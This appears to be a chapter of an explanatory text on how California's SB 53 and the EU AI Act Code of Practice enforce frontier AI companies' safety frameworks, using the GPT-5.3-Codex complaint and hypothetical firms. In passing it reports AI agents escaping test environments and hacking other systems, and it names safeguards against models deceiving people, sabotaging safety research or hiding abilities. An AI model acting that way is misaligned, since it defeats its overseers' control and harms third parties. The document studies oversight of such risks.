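California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

1. The company must publish a framework on its website. It has to describe, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally.
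2. It must follow that framework. The bill's summary in *SB 53* uses the words "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish".
3. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
4. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance.
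5. If it fails in any of these duties, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. These provisions may reveal some internal failures that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

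Suppose Larkfield's published framework forbids a release unless its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. If Larkfield releases a model with a filter that blocks 91%, it has failed to follow its framework and the attorney general can sue. Now suppose that on 3 March Larkfield lowers the pass mark to 90%, and on 4 March it releases the same model. It has followed the framework in force that day. It has until 2 April to publish the new text and its reasons, by which time people have been using the model for four weeks. (If the old text stays on the website in the meantime, the attorney general might argue that it misleads the public.)

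SB 53 makes a voluntary promise legally binding for as long as the company keeps it in its framework, but the law doesn't stop the company from removing it. Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The duty to explain changes also depends on the term "material modification", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out the law doesn't define. When Google DeepMind deleted "2x" from a threshold, for instance, its lawyers could have called the edit a clarification, while a critic could have called it material. There is no sign yet that the rule has made companies' accounts more complete. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate of silent revision was 60% across the three revisions before 2026 and 67% across the five since.

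The fine is small compared with what a company may gain from a release. In the earlier example of Larkfield and Brightwater, each company earned an extra $20 million by breaking its promise to pause. Even if a company were sure to be fined $1 million, the maximum for one violation, it would still be $19 million better off, so the fine alone wouldn't change its decision. A lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad publicity, and a court might count several violations.

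### How the European rules differ

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework, carry it out and keep it up to date.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
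|---|---|---|
| Which changes to the framework need an account | Material modifications | Every update |
| What the company must provide | The new text and a justification | A changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Who receives it | The public | The Commission's AI Office, without redactions; the public gets a summary where this is necessary to deal with the risks |
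| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rule leaves less room for argument, because a company doesn't have to decide whether a change is material before it writes a changelog entry. The AI Office can also compare the full versions and catch a missing entry, but the public depends on the Office to do this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, drew a similar contrast between California, which makes companies publish information about individual models, and the EU, which makes them give it to regulators. The two systems could work well together if the public spotted suspicious changes and the AI Office demanded the full texts.

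The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that it can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. The maximum fine would be

3% × €2 billion = €60 million

This is well above the $20 million that Larkfield gained by breaking its promise, and even with only a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would be €30 million. However, the Commission fines companies for violating the AI Act, and a company that breaks its own framework doesn't automatically violate the Act. Breaking the framework would be evidence that the company hadn't managed its risks as the Act requires.

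### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document about their legal duties alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. When Anthropic introduced it in December 2025, the company said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and might exceed or differ from the legal requirements. OpenAI's document, from May 2026, builds on its Preparedness Framework.

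A company can have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. A legal filing must cover every subject on the legislators' list, while a voluntary policy can include plans the company isn't sure it can achieve. But having two documents makes it less clear which promises a court can enforce. Suppose Larkfield keeps the 95% pass mark in its voluntary policy and writes in its legal framework only that it will use "appropriate filters". If it then releases a model with a 91% filter, it has clearly broken the voluntary promise. But the attorney general would have to show that the voluntary policy forms part of the legal framework, that the filter was not "appropriate", or that Larkfield had misled the public.

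OpenAI has tied its legal document so closely to its Preparedness Framework that keeping the two apart would be harder for it than for Anthropic. Anthropic's equivalent documents are more clearly separate, but it has withdrawn earlier versions of the legal one, which makes changes to it harder to track.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required.

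The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were required only when that level occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in OpenAI's proxy tests, and that the company's own experts agreed.

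| Model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity, with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High in cybersecurity, without long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Larkfield's policy could easily contain a similar ambiguity. Suppose Larkfield wrote, "Models that break into ten networks need monitoring for sabotage, given that they can work unaided for days." The "given that" clause could be the reason for a rule that covers every model that breaks into ten networks, or it could limit the rule to those that can also work unaided for days.

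OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy. A model that can't pursue a plan for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage, so the extra safeguards might achieve little. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025 and could have corrected the sentence at any point before a model reached the High level. It explained what it meant only when it released a model that complied under just one of the two readings. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, given how little the proxy tests could establish.

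The ambiguity matters legally because the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had violated its own framework. If the sentence has two reasonable meanings, OpenAI can argue that it complied with one of them. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour The Midas Project's reading, but they are reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. When The Midas Project complained, no court had settled which approach applies to a safety framework. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

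Even without a fine, OpenAI had to respond to the complaint by stating publicly which reading it followed, and it will find it difficult to adopt a different one later. Under the White House commitments, it could have ignored the question.

### Investigations by other authorities

A company that fails to do what it has told the public it does can break laws other than SB 53. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the July break-in at Hugging Face, saying that the company had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure and isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. These are allegations, and the attorneys general asked OpenAI for information in the letter.

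CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI and was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law about safety frameworks. If a company told customers that it applied a safeguard and its records showed otherwise, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive. It hasn't announced any finding against either company.

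Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought an exemption for research put such testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the Commission could have strong powers over models on the market but little power over experiments on unreleased models, where the incidents happened.

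An investigator with a subpoena can legally compel a company to answer, which METR and Byrne cannot do. But the investigator may keep the answers confidential, and the process is slow. By contrast, the embedded evaluators published their conclusions about Anthropic within a week of finishing their work.

### Whether penalties reward vague promises

If a government fines companies for breaking their own promises, companies have a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield writes that its filter "will block at least 95% of dangerous requests", while Brightwater writes that it "will use appropriate filters". Both filters block 91%. Larkfield faces a fine for missing its target and Brightwater probably doesn't, although their customers face the same risk. Larkfield's lawyers will then recommend Brightwater's wording for the next version.

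American courts have treated companies' ethics codes similarly. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating its code of conduct. The shareholders argued that by publicising the code, the company had misled them about how its executives behaved. The court held that such codes were aspirations, and that publishing one did not amount to claiming that everyone at the company followed it. A company that had published a precise factual claim would have been easier to sue. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on an unclear sentence.

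The safety frameworks provide mixed evidence. Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all loosened promises since SB 53 took effect, as one would expect if the objection were right. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in 2025, before California's governor signed the bill.

Some promises have also become firmer under the new law, such as xAI's yearly risk assessment and Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports, but these commit the companies to assess or report, not to stop. The threat of fines may therefore be pushing companies to make precise promises about paperwork and vague ones about releases, though competition and the cost of pausing would produce the same pattern.

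A better test would compare each company's legal document with its voluntary one. If fear of penalties makes companies vague, the legal text should be vaguer where the two overlap, and the gap should widen after a lawsuit. Researchers could also compare companies above SB 53's revenue threshold with similar ones below it, though few companies below the threshold build comparably powerful models.

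The objection is strongest against a law that leaves the content of the promise entirely to the company. SB 53 comes close, since it requires a framework to describe thresholds but lets the company decide how exactly to define them. Signatories of the EU Code have less freedom. For each systemic risk, they generally have to define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one their model hasn't reached, and explain how they will keep the risk acceptable. A company could still set those levels too high, but the AI Office would have a number or a test to challenge.
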